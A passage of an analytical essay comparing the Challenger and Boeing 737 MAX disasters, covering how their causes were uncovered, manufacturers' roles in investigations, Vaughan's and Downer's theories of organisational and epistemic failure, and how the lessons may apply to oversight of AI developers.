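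The commission's report blamed no one above middle management for Challenger. The House committee wrote that every level had known about the joint, which was much less comfortable for headquarters.

### What brought the causes out

| What released the cause | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mandate | A presidential order created a commission that could question NASA's managers. | The House committee investigated both Boeing and the FAA for 18 months. |
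| Power to compel documents | Federal agencies had to supply what the commission needed. The order gave it no power to subpoena Morton Thiokol. | Delaware law let shareholders inspect some of Boeing's records, which exposed the board's neglect of safety. |
| Protected witnesses | None when it mattered. Congress defended McDonald only after he had spoken. | Whistleblowers contacted the House committee directly, but the best evidence on MCAS came from documents. |
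| Independent expertise | Feynman tested the rubber himself, and outside rocket specialists checked the official tests. | The international panel found no documented safety analysis of the low-speed version of MCAS. |
| The press | The New York Times published Cook's memo, and NPR reported what was said on the call. | Within a day of the second crash, reporters were suggesting that MCAS had misfired. |

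After Challenger, the New York Times story led to the closed meeting of 10 February. NASA's managers had to answer questions there because the commission had an outside mandate, and McDonald corrected them. Without the story, the commission might still have learned of the engineers' advice, but probably later.

Reporters suspected MCAS early on, as Ari Schulman recalls in The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen"* (2025), and they were right. But outsiders could not tell from the crash why Boeing had relied on one sensor. They needed the company's documents to find out.

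Expertise alone did not reveal the causes. Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019) argues that the FAA lacked the direct expertise to detect design failures and deferred to Boeing, which fairly describes the original certification. But by February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office understood MCAS, and its draft review still found nothing that required correction in an aircraft the FAA itself had approved.

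### Manufacturers inside the investigation

Boeing's engineers advised both crash investigations under Annex 13. There were reasons to involve them besides their knowledge of MCAS. Boeing had the rig on which the Ethiopian team tested the trim wheel, and it worked with the NTSB to repeat the sensor test from Denpasar.

A manufacturer that takes part in an investigation can also correct the rest of its fleet sooner. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, the sociologist of technology John Downer attributes much of the industry's reliability to learning from failures. He writes that this required expensive research into accidents and near misses, and a willingness among companies to accept findings of fault. If investigators shut manufacturers out, they might get less of both.

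However, advisers have an obvious conflict of interest, since they may favour explanations that suit their employer. Collins Aerospace, for instance, reviewed its own sensor, and the Ethiopian bureau complained that it heard late about an error in Boeing's hazard analysis. Advisers also learn early what investigators suspect, while families wait for the lead country to publish.

Boeing's presence did not stop Indonesia or Ethiopia from blaming the design of MCAS. Advisers can do little to mislead investigators about a physical cause, because recorder data and wreckage can contradict them. They can much more easily mislead investigators about how a decision was made, because the company holds most of the records and investigators can't ask for a document they don't know exists. The House committee, working from Boeing's files, made the 10-second test public.

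The Challenger commission eventually settled on a sensible compromise in which engineers who knew the booster ran the tests, people involved in the launch decision stayed out, and outsiders checked the results. Air accident investigators could likewise refuse advisers who had approved the suspect system. The remaining advisers might still protect their employer, but they would not be defending their own decisions.

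### Organisations under the same pressure

Tight budgets and schedules are not enough to hide a dangerous fault, or far more organisations would have disasters. Diane Vaughan later looked for an organisation that had avoided them, and in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) she compared the shuttle programme with American air traffic control. Both depended on Congress for money, rarely had enough and worked to tight schedules, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes.

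Vaughan uses "system effects" to mean the ways political and economic conditions outside an organisation change its structure, and so change how people inside it do their jobs and interpret what they see. These effects began at NASA when its leaders, to get the shuttle approved, persuaded Congress that it would largely pay for itself by carrying cargo. NASA's budget then assumed a launch rate that the shuttle never reached. The agency contracted out work it had once done itself, many of its engineers moved to desk jobs keeping records, and it would not delay a launch unless data clearly showed a serious threat.

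Vaughan traces these effects in the launch-eve call. Morton Thiokol scheduled the call so that NASA could decide before workers began fuelling the tank after midnight, because emptying it would be costly. In the rush, the engineers divided up the charts, and some wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data others were still preparing. Some of those data contradicted the 53°F limit. According to Vaughan, the engineers in Utah did not know during the break that many people at the other two sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

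Air traffic control also had a crisis in 2004, when the FAA moved radar controllers from Boston and from Manchester, New Hampshire, into one building during a staff shortage. The controllers had worked elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms, and in the large, bright new room they had trouble hearing each other. Supervisors could not reach them quickly. The Manchester controllers received Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's more complex airspace, and the first two to train for it failed.

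A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room, divided the airspace differently and tied pay to skill. Vaughan credits the controllers' standing for these changes. Since the 1990s, controllers had held a legal right to help shape new technology and working arrangements, and their union could argue with managers at every level.

The FAA runs air traffic control, which is Vaughan's example of success, but it also certified the MAX and contributed heavily to that failure. This supports her view that outside pressure does not determine the outcome. Her explanation of the difference is weaker, because controllers handle standard aircraft all day and see many of their mistakes immediately, whereas NASA had flown an experimental vehicle 24 times. Faster feedback could explain much of the controllers' better record, regardless of what rights they had.

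The idea of system effects fits the MAX well, because competition from Airbus affected what Boeing promised airlines, and those promises affected how Boeing's staff described MCAS to the FAA. Vaughan's earlier idea, the normalisation of deviance, fits less well. NASA's engineers saw O-ring damage on flight after flight and accepted each case, but MCAS had no such record before the Lion Air crash. Boeing relied instead on an old assumption about pilots that it had barely tested.

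### Could anyone have foreseen the failures?

Downer doubts that every accident has warning signs that somebody could have recognised. His *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a technical assumption that engineers had good reason to hold but that proved wrong.

His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had designed the metal skin so that reinforcing straps would contain cracks up to 40 inches long. It had pressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's design life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had poorly bonded metal sheets and flew in salty air. Tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into one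 too long for the straps to stop.

Engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a test, so they include what they think matters. If their theory leaves out something important, their tests will probably leave it out too. Downer contrasts the resulting "epistemic accidents" with the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which trivial faults happen to coincide in a complex system. The same coincidence is unlikely to occur twice, but a wrong assumption can keep causing accidents until engineers discover it. Epistemic accidents should also be more common in novel designs.

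Downer (2019) suggested in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that engineers might have been unable to recognize the danger to Challenger beforehand. He pointed out that a complex machine normally departs from predictions in many ways, so engineers may not be able to tell which departures are dangerous until one causes a disaster.

Downer's argument fits part of the story, including the overlooked possibility that the putty would delay the gas. It also makes the engineers' acceptance of the first O-ring damage in 1981 easier to understand. But it does not fit the launch decision, because by then Morton Thiokol had tested the rubber in the cold and its engineers had correctly predicted which part would fail and why.

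Downer does not present the two MAX crashes as examples of his theory. In his essay on the door plug, he called them "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings". Rose (2024) argued that government agencies, academics and standards bodies already knew that airliners could have severe design flaws. The Boeing engineer who asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS had given a more specific warning.

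One of Downer's other points does apply to the MAX. He wrote that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. Boeing took advantage of that difficulty when it presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

Downer recognised that people might use the idea of epistemic accidents to escape blame, and he had no simple rule for deciding which accidents were blameless. A reasonable test is whether anyone at the time had a specific reason to doubt the assumption that proved wrong, and whether those in charge then checked it properly. By that test, neither the launch decision nor the design of MCAS was blameless.

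### Warnings that never come true

After a disaster, investigators can often find someone who had doubts. The public mostly hears about the warnings that came true, which Schulman calls "disastership bias" in The New Atlantis. Organisations can't act on every warning, and they don't know in advance which ones are right.

In both cases, some warnings concerned hazards that did not cause the disasters. McDonald also warned of ice on the pad and rough seas, neither of which destroyed Challenger. FAA specialists had worried about the MAX's rudder cable, which played no part in either crash.

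A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Dalal and his fellow statisticians estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with 2 per cent at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for warmer weather made sense unless the delay was more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. If waiting had reduced the risk by only a tenth as much, it would still have made sense unless the delay was more than about a ninetieth as bad as that loss.

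This reasoning is more persuasive because, as Vaughan notes, Morton Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, so NASA could not treat its advice as routine.

The argument that mistakes are obvious only in hindsight excuses the decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash better than it excuses the aircraft's design. Comparing readings from two sensors already on the aircraft would probably have been a modest change in 2016. Grounding the fleet in late 2018 would have cost far more, and the FAA's own estimate implied that another crash within months was unlikely. The estimate was doubtful, but another crash was not certain when officials relied on it.

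Ignoring some warnings is much harder to excuse. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. Pilots had reported the danger to a federal safety system at least four times since 1991, and the official flight paths were only 15 feet apart vertically at their closest point. Schulman thinks organisations have the most trouble hearing warnings that cast doubt on a whole programme. The collision also weakens Vaughan's comparison, because it happened in the system she had used as the safe example.

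Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, discusses Carl Macrae's study of how civil aviation learns from near misses. Such studies can show how people noticed a fault and got others to act before anyone died, a comparison that the records of Challenger and the MAX cannot provide.

### Applying the cases to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face four mechanisms seen in earlier disasters, including Challenger and the MAX:

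- Production pressure makes those who urge caution prove their case.
- Companies treat past releases without disaster as evidence of safety.
- Safety findings fail to reach the people who decide on releases.
- Oversight loses its independence, as when developers enforce their own rules.

Several of these mechanisms operated together in both the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, so their claim that each appeared alone in the historical cases is hard to accept.

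Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also draw on both cases in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn that good test results for an AI model do not show that the wider system of people and software is safe.

Barkett and colleagues propose outside evaluators who do not depend on developers for access, and anonymous incident reporting like aviation's. The Reagan collision suggests that reporting achieves little unless someone has to respond. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers software that carries out tasks autonomously. It calls for developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools used, so that investigators can work out why an agent caused harm.

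Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove standards at AI companies are slipping. Safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies fit their theory, but could also occur if companies were learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are more diffuse than O-ring damage, which engineers could measure. AI developers are also more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to slipping standards.
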